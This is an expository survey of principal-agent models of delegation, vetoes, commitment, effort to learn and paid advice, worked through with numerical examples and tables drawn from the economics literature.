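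Baker and colleagues compare two settings that differ in who knows what, and find that this difference affects more than how well informed the decisions are. One likely reason is that a boss with more information is also more tempted to overrule decisions. She has no grounds for reversing a decision if she learns nothing before it takes effect, but she always has grounds if she can work out exactly what she would prefer.

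Alonso and Matouschek put this idea into a repeated version of the standard model. The principal faces the same kind of decision in every period, each time with a new agent who knows how she treated his predecessors. If she overrules one of them, later agents stop trusting her, and from then on their advice is only as informative as the one-shot model allows.

Let δ be her discount factor, the weight she gives to a loss in the next period relative to the same loss now. With b = 0.1, overruling gains her 0.01 once. Afterwards she loses 0.0308 per period instead of 0.0100. The difference of 0.0208 in every future period is worth 0.0208 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so she keeps her promise if

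0.01 ≤ 0.0208 × δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.32. In general, δ must be at least as large as her loss from delegation divided by her loss from advice. Since delegation improves faster than advice as the bias shrinks, a small bias makes the promise easier to keep. A cap helps as well, because it makes the arrangement more valuable to her without adding to the temptation.

| Bias b | Gain from overruling once | Lowest δ that sustains full delegation | Lowest δ that sustains the best cap |
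|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | none | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | none | 0.95 |

A discount factor of 0.32 is very low for yearly decisions, but δ also reflects the chance that there will be another decision. A value this low would fit a head office that cares about next year as much as this one, but thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the division will be sold before then. If everyone knew which decision was the last, the principal would overrule it, since she would no longer need the agents' trust. The agents would foresee this, so delegation would fail at the last decision, then at the one before it, and so on back to the first.

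The principal may also break her word when a decision is unusually important. At δ = 0.9, her future losses from overruling are about 0.19, so she would keep her word on a decision with 18 times the usual stakes but not on one with 19 times. She would need to be more patient if agents forgave a breach after a few periods, while a δ of 0.12 would be enough if they never told her anything useful again.

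### When the principal can promise only a little

A principal who is too impatient for full delegation can still promise smaller concessions. Alonso and Matouschek measure her commitment power by q, the furthest she can credibly go from the decision she prefers given what she has learned. If q is at least b, and the distribution meets the condition for interval delegation, a cap is best. Commitment power beyond b doesn't help her, because under the cap she never has to accept a decision more than b above the one she wants.

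If q is less than b, she cannot get the agent to reveal any state exactly, and her best arrangement is a menu of separate decisions. Alonso and Matouschek give the example of a business school dean who lets a department make either two junior offers or one senior offer, but not three junior offers, even if the junior candidates turn out to be better.

With b = 0.1 and δ = 0.17, for example, full delegation would break down. But the principal can promise to choose 0.05 more than she would like after every message. This offsets half of the agent's bias, so his advice becomes as precise as if his bias were 0.05, with three intervals instead of two. In effect, he chooses among 0.117, 0.35 and 0.783. Her expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0184, and she keeps the promise because breaking it would gain her only 0.0025. She gets the same benefit as she would from appointing an intermediary with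 a bias of 0.05.

She might also outsource the decision, which Alonso and Matouschek find can be optimal only if her commitment power is small enough.

In *The Burden of Past Promises*, a preliminary draft, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014) consider an owner who benefits from delegating only if her employee chooses her preferred project, but who never learns whether that project was available. Under the best relational contract, the firm becomes more rigid over time and its profits decline. A relationship can therefore sustain delegation at first but give the employee less and less useful freedom.

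### Why a veto can hurt the person who holds it

A principal who does not want to give up all control might keep a veto. Under veto-based delegation, the agent proposes a decision and the principal either accepts it or imposes a default, but she cannot amend the proposal. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) gives several examples, including shareholder votes on mergers proposed by the board and some British delegated legislation, which becomes law unless Parliament disapproves it within 40 days. A person who can switch off a machine but cannot redo its work has a similar power.

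Dessein found that a veto usually hurts the principal, and an example shows why. Suppose that b = 0.1 and the default is 0.5, which she would choose without any information. If the agent always proposed what he wanted, she would veto every proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, because the default would be closer to the state. An agent who wants 0.65 would therefore propose more than 0.7. But then she would suspect proposals just above 0.7 and start to veto those too.

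In one equilibrium, she accepts nothing between 0.5 and 0.9. The agent settles for the default in states from 0.4 to 0.6 and proposes 0.9 in states from 0.6 to 0.8. She is indifferent between 0.9 and the default, because the average state in which he proposes 0.9 is 0.7, halfway between the two. In all other states he gets what he wants. Her expected loss is 0.0153, about 50% more than under full delegation. In a more favourable equilibrium she also accepts 0.7, but her expected loss is still 0.0113. The veto creates a gap in the decisions open to the agent, and in the uniform model such a gap only makes his decisions less precise.

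The veto pays when the bias is larger. If b = 0.3 and she refuses everything above the same default of 0.5, she loses 0.069, compared with 0.09 under full delegation and 0.083 if she decides alone. Mylovanov restates Dessein's limit for the uniform case. With a default d, full delegation is better as long as

b ≤ (1 − d)/3,

and above this limit the veto is better, provided the principal is not too risk-averse. For a default of 0.5 the limit is 0.167.

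### Choosing the default

The limit falls as the default rises. With a default of 0.9 it is 0.033, so at b = 0.1 the veto is better than full delegation. The veto also reproduces the best cap. The agent proposes what he wants whenever that is 0.9 or less. The principal would prefer something lower, but she accepts because the default is even further from what she wants. She vetoes any higher proposal, as long as she does not take it as evidence of an unusually high state. Her expected loss is 0.0087.

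Mylovanov generalises this as the Veto-Power Principle. With a suitable default, any outcome that the principal could achieve by committing to a delegation set is also an equilibrium under a veto, and she never has to promise to accept anything. She only has to fix the default in advance and give up every other way of interfering. If she could also impose 0.6, she would impose it in place of proposals between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent would inflate those proposals again.

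The principle requires each party's losses to be symmetric around their preferred decision. It also fails if the agent wants a higher decision than the principal in low states but a lower one in high states. Some delegation sets then have no equivalent under a veto, though the principal may never want to use them. In Mylovanov's example of such preferences, full delegation is her best choice, and a veto with a default in the middle reproduces it.

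In the standard model the best default is 1 − b, so a less biased agent calls for a more extreme default, such as 0.95 for a bias of 0.05. An extreme default is dangerous if the parties do not coordinate on the right equilibrium. With a default of 0.9, for example, there is also an equilibrium in which the principal rejects every proposal and gets 0.9 in every state. Her expected loss is then 0.243, almost three times her loss if she decided alone. This equilibrium is not very plausible, because she has to read even a modest request as a sign of a high state. Mylovanov acknowledges that veto games typically have several equilibria, and points to a case in which NASA and Congress wrote down what each expected of the other.

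A veto has practical advantages over a delegation set. The principal has to specify only one decision, instead of describing in advance everything the agent may do. A veto can also protect her in court. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a member's unofficial opinion, which a competitor had used to drive a manufacturer out of business. The society had not authorised the opinion, but the member appeared to be speaking for it. The society later required that opinions be reviewed and approved by someone who had not helped to prepare them.

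Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Dessein without letting the principal design the default. In his model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of disagreement if the veto leads the agent to drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are likely enough.

The disagreement arises from differences in what the default is and how often the principal wants it. When a manager needs approval for an investment, the default is not to invest, which the principal prefers whenever the project is bad. In the standard model, the best decision can lie anywhere on the scale, so a default in the middle is right only by chance. A veto is therefore more useful for screening out bad projects than for adjusting the size of good ones. But the threat of being overruled may still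 reduce the agent's effort to find good projects.

### Committing only to exclude decisions

Some principals can rule out decisions in advance but cannot promise how they will choose among the rest. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) gives university tenure as an example. At the end of a probationary period, the university must either promote or dismiss a lecturer. It has ruled out compromises such as a pay rise without tenure, but it has not promised to follow the department's recommendation.

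Excluding decisions helps because the agent would exaggerate if the principal could make small corrections. If the university could reply to a lukewarm recommendation with a deferral, departments would write fewer lukewarm recommendations. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the principal should keep only a finite number of decisions. In the uniform case, each of these decisions is higher than she would prefer after hearing the agent's recommendation, but the next lower one would be no better for her.

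With b = 0.1, she can keep the options 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The agent recommends 0.5 when the state is between 0.3 and 0.5. The state then averages 0.4, so she would like to choose 0.4, but she has excluded it. Since 0.3 is no closer to 0.4 than 0.5 is, she follows his recommendation. If she had also kept 0.4, she would choose it here, and he would change what he recommended.

She sometimes does better with fewer options. With b = 0.2, she could keep three decisions, but they would have to be far apart for her to follow the agent's advice. The best three are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.0433. If she keeps only 0.29 and 0.71, her expected loss falls to 0.0392.

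| What the principal can commit to | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.2 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she asks for advice | 0.0308 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| Excluding some decisions | 0.0113 | 0.0392 | 0.0577 |
| Full delegation | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| The best cap, or a veto with the best default | 0.0087 | 0.0293 | 0.0540 |

Most of the benefit of commitment therefore comes from the power to exclude decisions. When the bias b is very small, the principal's loss with exclusion is about 4b²/3, only a third more than under full delegation, while her loss from advice is about b/3. When the bias is larger, exclusion can be better than full delegation because she can cap the agent's decision. Kolotilin and colleagues also find that exclusion is better than full delegation at any bias if she is close to risk-neutral, since she is then less concerned about imprecise decisions.

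### Random vetoes

All these arrangements rely on the agent wanting different decisions in different states. A financial adviser who earns the highest commission on one product may recommend it to everybody. If the client lets him choose from a range, he picks the same product whatever he knows, so delegation makes no use of his knowledge.

Hu and Lei (2022) show in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that a principal can still learn from such an agent if she commits to a random veto. In their example, a policymaker can adopt a mild policy, adopt an aggressive one, or keep the status quo. There are two equally likely states, and each new policy suits a different one. She gains 1 from a suitable policy, loses 3 from an unsuitable one, and gets 0 from the status quo. Her adviser knows the state but cares only about which option is chosen. He values the status quo at 0, the mild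 policy at 1 and the aggressive policy at 2.

Without commitment, she would keep the status quo and get 0. Suppose instead she promises to accept the mild policy whenever he proposes it and to veto the aggressive one half the time. Both proposals are then worth 1 to him on average, so he has no reason to lie. If he proposes the suitable policy in each state, she gets 3/4 on average.

The promise is hard for the principal to keep, because she has to reject the aggressive policy half the time even when the adviser proposes it honestly and she knows it is right. In Dessein's and Mylovanov's models, the principal needs no such promise, because she decides whether to veto after she sees the proposal. The scheme also requires her to know the adviser's preferences exactly. If the aggressive policy were worth 2.1 to him, he would propose it in both states, and she would lose 0.5 on average.

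Hu and Lei prove that in the general model, with many states and possible decisions, a random veto of this kind is the best rule that gives the agent no reason to lie. In their main case, the principal vetoes only above some threshold, and does so more often as the state becomes more extreme.

### When the informed party holds the veto

Sometimes the party who lacks information makes the proposal and the informed party can reject it. For example, a legislature may send a spending bill to a president without knowing how much spending he would accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who can offer a menu of options, from which the other party picks one or keeps the status quo. A bill that authorises spending up to some limit is such a menu if the president controls the agencies that spend the money.

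Suppose the status quo is 0 and the legislature wants 1. The president's preferred amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only he knows it. If the legislature insists on 1, he vetoes the bill whenever he wants less than 0.5. If the legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 1, it loses 0.5 on average. If it lets him choose any amount up to 1, he always gets what he wants, and the legislature loses only 0.33 on average. No narrower range would do better.

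Now suppose the president's preferred amount lies between 0.5 and 1.5. He will accept 1 rather than keep the status quo, so the legislature offers only 1. Kartik and colleagues show more generally that, when the menu is an interval, the proposer should give the other party less discretion as their preferences become more likely to agree. In the standard model, by contrast, the principal gives a less biased agent more discretion, because she wants him to use his knowledge and his bias does her less harm. The legislature has no use for the president's knowledge, since it wants 1 whatever he prefers. It gives him discretion only to avoid a veto, so it gives him less when a veto is unlikely and more when it is more averse to risk.

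## Formal authority, real authority and the effort to learn

In most of the models so far, the agent knows the state from the start. But a division manager may have to spend weeks finding out what a plant would cost and who would buy its products, and he will work harder at this if he expects his findings to influence the decision. The choice between advice and delegation therefore affects how much the agent learns, as well as how well the principal can use what he learns.

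*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets out a model of this problem that later laboratory experiments use. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over the board, but top executives often dominate it, and they in turn often approve whatever the divisions propose. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, which could include an AI adviser whose recommendations nobody has time to check.

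### How authority affects effort

In the model, the principal and the agent can carry out one project or none. All the projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither would want to pick one at random. The principal either learns what every project is worth, with probability E, or learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

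If the principal keeps authority and is informed, she chooses her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it may suit her and the alternative is to do nothing. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority. If she delegates and the agent is informed, he chooses his favourite. If she delegates but only she is informed, she suggests her favourite and he accepts it.

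Suppose that each party's favourite project is worth 1 to that party. The agent's favourite is also worth 1 to the principal with probability α, and otherwise nothing. Her favourite is worth 1 to him with probability β. If effort costs them E² and e², their expected payoffs when she keeps authority are

- principal: E + (1 − E)eα − E²
- agent: Eβ + (1 − E)e − e²

and when she delegates they are

- principal: eα + (1 − e)E − E²
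- agent: e + (1 − e)Eβ − e².

When the principal keeps authority, the agent's knowledge affects the choice only if she has learned nothing, so his gain from learning is 1 − E. When she delegates, he can always use what he learns. He gives up only the chance that she would have suggested something he liked, so his gain is 1 − βE. He therefore puts more effort into learning under delegation, which Aghion and Tirole call greater initiative. She puts in less, because her knowledge now matters only when he has none.

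The next table gives the results when β is 0.5.

| Chance α that his favourite suits her | Who has authority | Her chance of learning | His chance of learning | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Principal | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.296 |
| 0.5 | Agent | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.296 | 0.327 |
| 0.9 | Principal | 0.355 | 0.323 | 0.416 | 0.281 |
| 0.9 | Agent | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.467 | 0.327 |

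The principal should keep authority when α is 0.5 and delegate when it is 0.9. She is indifferent between the two when α is about 0.63.

If neither party changed their effort, delegation would reduce her payoff by Ee(1 − α), because who has authority matters only when both are informed and want different projects. This loss of control is 0.061 when α is 0.5 and 0.011 when it is 0.9. The offsetting benefit, from his greater effort and her saved effort, is 0.031 when α is 0.5 and 0.063 when it is 0.9.

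As in Dessein's model, delegation is better when the agent's preferences are close to the principal's. In that model delegation makes better use of knowledge the agent already has, but here it also gives him a reason to learn more.

### Which decisions to delegate

Delegation is less attractive to the principal when the agent trusts her. He knows he would be happy with her suggestion, so he leaves more of the work to her. If α is 0.9 but her favourite project always suits him (β = 1), delegation gives her 0.411, slightly less than the 0.416 she gets by keeping authority.

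If the principal already knows a subject well, for example from long experience, she needs the agent's initiative less and should keep the decision. For this reason, Aghion and Tirole expect firms to centralise decisions about their core business.

Delegation can also make a job more attractive to the agent. If the principal cares only about this effect, she should delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to him, such as the choice of his clothes and hairstyle. Aghion and Tirole point out that firms often leave purchasing and manufacturing decisions to their divisions but centralise advertising and bargaining with unions, which affect the whole firm. They consider this pattern consistent with their theory but not conclusive evidence for it.

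The principal's formal authority can also discourage the agent from sharing what he already knows. Suppose he could tell her which projects are worth investigating, which would make her search easier. If he has authority, he always wants to help her, because her knowledge is useful to him when his own search fails. If she has authority, helping her makes it more likely that she will overrule him, so he helps only if β, the chance that he will like her choice, is greater than e, his own chance of finding his favourite. In the example with α = 0.5, he keeps quiet if β is below 0.286.

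### Overload as a promise not to interfere

A principal who keeps formal authority can more credibly promise not to overrule an informed agent when it is hard for her to learn enough to interfere.

Suppose that α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and the principal supervises three managers instead of one. Her cost is the square of her total effort, so each additional manager raises the cost of looking into the others' projects. Her chance of learning about any one manager's projects falls from 0.355 to 0.099, and each manager's chance of learning rises from 0.323 to 0.450. Her payoff per manager, after the cost of her effort, rises from 0.416 to 0.435. If α is 0.5 instead, supervising three managers lowers her payoff per manager from 0.327 to 0.268, because with so little oversight too many projects that are worthless to her go ahead.

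Aghion and Tirole prove that a firm should always hire until the principal is overloaded, meaning that the last subordinate is worth the attention he takes up only because hiring him makes the others work harder. They note that the principal could not get the same effect by promising to take her afternoons off, because she could always go back to the office.

Distance can have the same effect as overload. A head office on another continent has more difficulty investigating a division's projects, so the manager has less reason to fear that it will interfere. Urgency also gives the agent real authority. If a product will soon be obsolete, a long investigation would use up most of the time in which the product can earn money, so the principal approves the proposal after a quick look.

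These arrangements help most when full delegation is too dangerous, for instance because the agent might occasionally make a disastrous choice. In the example with α = 0.9, an overloaded principal with three managers still gets less per manager than the 0.467 she would get by delegating to one. A principal can also let the agent start without approval but keep the right to stop him at a cost. She will then intervene only when the stakes exceed that cost, which preserves some of his initiative.

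### When the need to persuade makes the agent work harder

In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegating the decision affects the agent's effort only because a principal who keeps authority may learn enough to overrule him. If she could learn nothing herself, he would work equally hard either way and the same project would go ahead.

In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) reach the opposite conclusion about delegation. In their model, a principal who asks for advice relies entirely on the expert for information, but she can choose any decision on a scale, so she can correct for his bias. The expert can also choose how much to learn, instead of learning everything or nothing.

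Preferences are as in the uniform-quadratic model. The expert learns about the state by running trials, each of which costs him c and succeeds with a probability equal to the state. After k successes in n trials, the best estimate of the state is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The expected squared error with n trials is 1/(6(n + 2)).

An expert with a small bias can report his results honestly because only finitely many estimates are possible, just as an agent can when the possible states are widely spaced. Neighbouring estimates are 1/(n + 2) apart, and honest reporting requires his bias b to be at most half that distance. The principal then gets all his information and makes an unbiased decision. Delegation would use the same information but add a loss of b².

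She may also be able to make him learn more than he would if he were making the decision himself. If she can see how many trials he has run, she can ignore his advice unless he has run enough. Suppose c = 0.01 and b = 0.05.

| Arrangement | Number of trials | Her expected loss, including any trials she pays for |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the trials and decides | 2 | 0.0617 |
| She delegates the trials and the decision | 2 | 0.0442 |
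| She asks for advice, in the expert's preferred equilibrium | 2 | 0.0417 |
| She asks for advice and ignores him unless he runs six trials | 6 | 0.0208 |

The expert would rather run six trials than have the decision maker choose 1/2 without listening to him. But her threat to ignore a less diligent expert may not be credible, since both would benefit if she listened to whatever he had learned. Argenziano and colleagues reply that courts behave this way. American rules of evidence require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data, and a judge will usually exclude an expert who falls short instead of hearing part of his testimony. Even without the threat, advice is better than delegation in the example, though only by b².

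The expert may overinvest even if the principal can't see how much work he has done. Suppose a trial costs 1/35. A single trial reduces the expected loss by only 1/36, so neither party would run one before making the decision alone. Under delegation, an expert with a bias of 0.05 would run no trials, and the principal's loss would be 0.0858.

Now suppose she asks for advice and expects him to have run one trial. She sets the decision at 1/3 if he reports a failure and 2/3 if he reports a success. If he skips the trial, he would like a decision of 0.55, but the closest he can get is 2/3, by reporting a success, and his expected loss is 0.0969. If he runs the trial and reports honestly, his expected loss is 0.0866, including the cost of the trial, so he runs it. The principal's expected loss is then 0.0556.

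These results do not overturn Dessein's finding for an expert who is already fully informed. When trials cost less, the expert runs more of them and his possible estimates lie closer together, so he reports honestly only if his bias is smaller. When the principal can observe the number of trials, Argenziano and colleagues' result guarantees that advice is better for biases up to about 0.108 if a trial costs 0.01, but only up to about 0.012 if it costs 0.0001.

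### Learning what the principal wants to know

An expert may also have to choose what to investigate. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay let him learn about which decision would be best for him and which would be best for the decision-maker. These two decisions are positively correlated, and both parties agree on the status quo until they learn something new. Learning takes no effort, and the decision-maker can see what the expert investigates but not what he finds.

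If the decision maker delegates to the expert, he learns exactly which decision is best for him and chooses it. If he collected the same information as an adviser, his bias would make his advice vague. When vagueness would hurt him enough, he does better to learn exactly which decision is best for her and only partly which is best for himself. Given what he knows, they can then prefer the same decision, so he can advise her honestly.

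For example, suppose that each party's best decision has a variance of 1 and that the correlation between them is 0.8. Delegation gives the decision-maker an expected loss of 0.4 and the expert none. If the expert removes the conflict by choosing his information in this way, advice gives each of them an expected loss of 0.2. Compared with delegation, she gains and he loses, but he may still prefer this to having her largely ignore him.

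Advice has this advantage when large changes of plan are likely, for example when a firm may either expand greatly in a new market or leave it. Large disagreements would otherwise be common in such cases, and biased advice would have little influence. The decision-maker must also be able to see what the expert investigates, as a firm can when an in-house consultant requests its files. If the expert could investigate in secret, he would go back to learning what was best for himself.

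Unlike Aghion and Tirole's principal, this decision-maker cannot investigate for herself. She can still change the status quo based on the expert's advice, because no option is so disastrous that she must avoid acting on incomplete information.

### Banning the compromise

A principal who can restrict the agent's choices can also make him learn by forbidding compromises. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, shows that the principal may want to do this even if she and the agent agree on the best decision in every state.

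In his example there are three states, low, middle and high, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and one suitable action for each. If the action is right, neither party loses anything. They each lose 4 if it is one step off and 16 if it is two steps off. Without information, the agent chooses the middle action and expects to lose 3, so learning the state is worth 3 to him.

If the principal bans the middle action, an uninformed agent has to choose an extreme one and expects to lose 7. An informed agent expects to lose only 1, because he misses the middle action only when the middle state occurs. The agent will therefore now give up as much as 6 to learn the state. The ban makes information more valuable to him because it hurts him more when he is uninformed.

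But the ban also forces a wrong decision in the middle state. If learning costs between 3 and 4, the ban raises the two parties' combined payoff, and she can compensate the agent for the additional work. If it costs between 4 and 6, the ban still makes him learn but reduces their combined payoff. More generally, Szalay finds that restrictions are not worth imposing on an agent who cares very little about the decision or so much that he would investigate anyway.

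Judges in criminal trials face a similar restriction, since they must convict or acquit even when the evidence is inconclusive. Szalay also compares recruiting in economics and political science departments. Committees in economics can reject a candidate, hold a preliminary interview or invite the candidate to visit, while those in political science cannot hold preliminary interviews. The threat works only if the principal keeps to the ban, because both the principal and the agent will want to lift it if the agent finds that the middle action is best.

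Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, add a bias to Szalay's problem. Their agent learns either the exact state or nothing, and effort makes learning more likely. In the uniform-quadratic model, an agent who has learned nothing prefers the decision 1/2 + b. If b is at most 1/4, the principal should forbid that decision and those close to it, however hard it is for the agent to learn.

If the gap extends a distance h on either side, it adds h² to the agent's expected loss when he is ignorant, but only 2h³/3 when he is informed. An ignorant agent always has to move to the edge of the gap, while an informed one would have chosen something inside it only in a small share of states. When h is 0.1, the added losses are 0.01 and about 0.0007. The principal also bears the added loss when the agent is informed, but she accepts it in return for more effort. She also sets the cap above 1 −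 b, because more freedom in high states makes learning more worthwhile for the agent.

When learning takes a lot of effort, Ball and Gao find that it can even make sense to add to the agent's options one decision that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent will choose it only if he finds that the state is very high and all his other options are much too low. But having this option gives him another reason to investigate.

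### Why a slightly biased expert can be better

If the agent already knows the state, the principal always prefers one with less bias. But with a gap, an unbiased agent's ignorance hurts her as much as it hurts him, because without information they both want 1/2.

With a bias of 0.05, an uninformed agent wants a decision of 0.55. If the principal forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.6, the agent is indifferent between 0.5 and 0.6, and by assumption he chooses 0.5, which is what she would choose without information. The gap therefore makes him worse off for being uninformed, but he still makes the decision she prefers.

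Under one of Ball and Gao's cost functions, the principal's expected loss can be slightly lower when the agent is biased. An unbiased agent learns the state about 65 per cent of the time, and the principal's expected loss under the best delegation set is 0.0294. If the agent's bias is 0.036, the principal can let him choose any decision up to about 0.42 or between about 0.65 and 0.99. He then learns the state 70 per cent of the time, and her expected loss is 0.0287.

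This improvement is only about 2 per cent, even though Ball and Gao find that bias helps most at about this level of cost. In their examples of this kind, the best bias never exceeds about 0.045. A principal therefore has little reason to seek out a biased expert, but she need not reject one because of a small bias if she can design the gap well.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to choose an expert who disagrees with the principal. In its model, the two parties want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. Suppose that a president is 80 per cent sure that policy R is right, and that the right policy is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing. A minister who shares her belief expects a payoff of 0.8 without investigating, so he would gain only 0.2 by learning the truth. A minister who thinks that the two policies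 are equally likely to be right would gain 0.5. If the effort of investigating lowers his payoff by 0.3, only the less certain minister will investigate.

In this simple example, the president should choose the most uncertain minister. But if ministers can also decide which evidence to look for, their beliefs affect both what they learn and how much they learn. Ilinov and colleagues show that the president should in that case choose a minister who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. The best choice is the same whether the minister decides or only makes a recommendation.

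Ilinov and colleagues also discuss a 2009 paper by Che and Kartik, in which the expert can hide his findings but cannot falsify them. In that model, an expert who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder because he needs evidence to change her mind. Ilinov and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the expert having no choice about what kind of evidence to collect. If he could choose, he might collect the kind that would persuade her, without learning more overall.

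## Paying for advice

A principal could also pay for honest advice. Head office might keep the right to decide and reward the division manager for modest requests. If the reward removed his reason to exaggerate, head office would no longer have to choose between losing information and losing control.

### The price of full honesty

Suppose the agent in the uniform-quadratic model reports y, and the principal sets the decision at y and pays him 2b(1 − y). His loss, less the payment, is

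(y − θ − b)² − 2b(1 − y).

As in the model with lying costs, a slight exaggeration is worth 2b per unit to the expert, but his pay falls by the same amount, so he gains nothing. For example, if b = 0.1 and the state is 0.4, he wants a decision of 0.5. Reporting 0.5 would get him that decision and a payment of 0.10. Reporting the true state, 0.4, pays him 0.12, and he loses 0.01 because the decision is lower than he wants, which leaves him with 0.11.

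The principal has to commit only to the payment, because once she knows the state, she prefers the decision she promised.

But honest advice is expensive. The average state is 1/2, so she pays b on average, while with full delegation she would lose b², which is less whenever b is below 1. At b = 0.1 she pays 0.1 on average, ten times the loss from delegation and more than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding without any information.

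This comparison assumes that the agent never has to pay the principal. Otherwise she could lower every payment by the same amount without changing his incentives. It also assumes that the two have equal stakes, meaning that each would give up the same amount of money to avoid a decision that misses their own ideal by a given distance. Suppose instead that missing the right budget by the full range would cost the firm £10 million, but the manager would give up only £200,000 to avoid missing his preferred budget by as much. At b = 0.1, paying for full honesty would then cost head office £20,000 on average, and full delegation would cost it £100,000. In general, full honesty costs less than full delegation when the ratio of the agent's stake to the principal's is below b.

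### Paying only in the lowest states

Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, show that a principal can always pay an expert to be fully honest, but that doing so is never her best option. In their model, she can commit to a payment schedule but not to a decision. A chief executive is in this position when she agrees an investment bank's fees in advance but remains free to decide on the deal.

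Paying for honest reports in high states is wasteful because it raises the payment needed in every lower state. Suppose b = 0.1 and the principal stops paying for reports above 0.9. The agent now says only that the state is in the top tenth, and she chooses 0.95. Her average loss from the vaguer report is less than 0.0001. Under the original schedule, she paid 0.02 in state 0.9. Now 0.0075 is enough to keep the agent from making the vague report in that state, which saves her 0.0125, and she can cut the payment by the same amount in every lower state.

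Krishna and Morgan's 2004 working paper derives the best contract for the uniform-quadratic case. The principal pays the agent to report the lowest states exactly. In all other states she pays nothing, and he gives ordinary, coarse advice. With b = 0.1, the payment falls from 0.05 in state 0 to 0.01 in state 0.2. Above 0.2, he tells her only whether the state is below or above 0.4, and she sets 0.3 or 0.7. Her total loss is 0.0247, including 0.006 in payments, compared with 0.0308 for unpaid advice.

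The decision maker never pays for an imprecise report, and she pays in at most a quarter of states. She gains most from paying when the bias is 1/4, the point at which unpaid advice becomes worthless. The best contract then reduces her loss from 0.0833 to 0.0606. She gains little from paying a nearly unbiased agent, and once the bias reaches 1/2, paying for honesty is not worthwhile in any state.

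### What commitment adds

If the principal can also commit to decisions, she can pay for a compromise instead of full honesty. For biases up to 1/3, her best contract is to cap decisions at 1 − b, as usual, and pay the expert in states below b. In those states, the decision is (3θ + b)/2, which lies between the one she wants and the one he wants. At b = 0.1, for example, she pays him 0.0075 in state 0 to accept a decision of 0.05 instead of 0.1. Between states 0.1 and 0.8, he gets the decision he wants and no payment.

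The next table gives her total loss, including payments, when both parties have equal stakes.

| Bias b | Unpaid advice | Advice with the best payments | Full delegation | Best cap, no payments | Best contract with full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0247 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0085 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0499 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0280 |
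| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0691 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0495 |

Paying for advice is therefore a poor substitute for delegating the decision when the bias is small. Krishna and Morgan find that paid advice beats full delegation only when b exceeds 0.244. Payments also add little to a cap. They reduce the principal's loss by a further b³/6, which is 2 per cent of the loss under the cap at b = 0.1 and 8 per cent at b = 0.3. Payments matter more when the agent is very biased. A cap alone is useless once b reaches 1/2, but a principal with full commitment can still gain from payments until b reaches 1.

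Ottaviani had earlier compared full honesty with delegation when the payment changes at a constant rate with the decision. With such payments, if they cannot be negative, a principal who delegates should pay nothing as long as b is below 1/2. Krishna and Morgan's contract does better because its payments stop at state b, so the principal does not pay for restraint in every state.

### When payments can go both ways

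The results change if the agent can pay the principal. Ottaviani assumes that the agent must accept or refuse the contract before he learns the state, and that the principal will choose 1/2 if he refuses. His expected loss would be b² + 1/12 if he refuses but only b² under honest advice, so he is willing to pay up to 1/12 on average for the contract. The principal can then charge him for high reports and pay him less for low ones. She learns the state exactly and also earns 1/12 on average.

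Delegation is still slightly better for her. She can tie his payment to the decision so that he chooses θ + b/2, halfway between what the two of them want. Their combined loss is then b²/2, compared with b² when she learns the state and chooses the decision she prefers. She keeps the difference and earns 1/12 + b²/2. At b = 0.1, that is 0.088 instead of 0.083, so the choice between advice and delegation hardly matters to her when the agent can pay.

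The decision maker loses this income from advice if the expert can walk away after learning the state. She then has to pay him b for a report of 0 and can charge him at most b for a report of 1, so the payments average zero, but she still gets exact information.

Whether payments can be negative also matters when the agent has to acquire the information first. In *Buying Opinions* (2022), the principal cannot see how much the agent learns or verify what he finds. She can still buy information efficiently if payments can be negative, even if he can leave after learning. She cannot do so if negative payments are ruled out and his alternatives to working for her are poor enough.

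### Buying authority

An agent who can pay may prefer to buy the right to decide. In *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, Foerster and Habermacher (2025) let the agent name one price for advising and another for deciding. Either price can be negative, meaning he pays the principal. She accepts one of the offers or decides alone.

Suppose b = 0.35. The principal would lose 0.1225 under full delegation, so without payments she would decide alone and lose 0.0833. The agent would then lose 0.2058, because her decision would reflect neither his information nor his bias. He can therefore offer her 0.0392 to let him decide, which makes him much better off without making her worse off.

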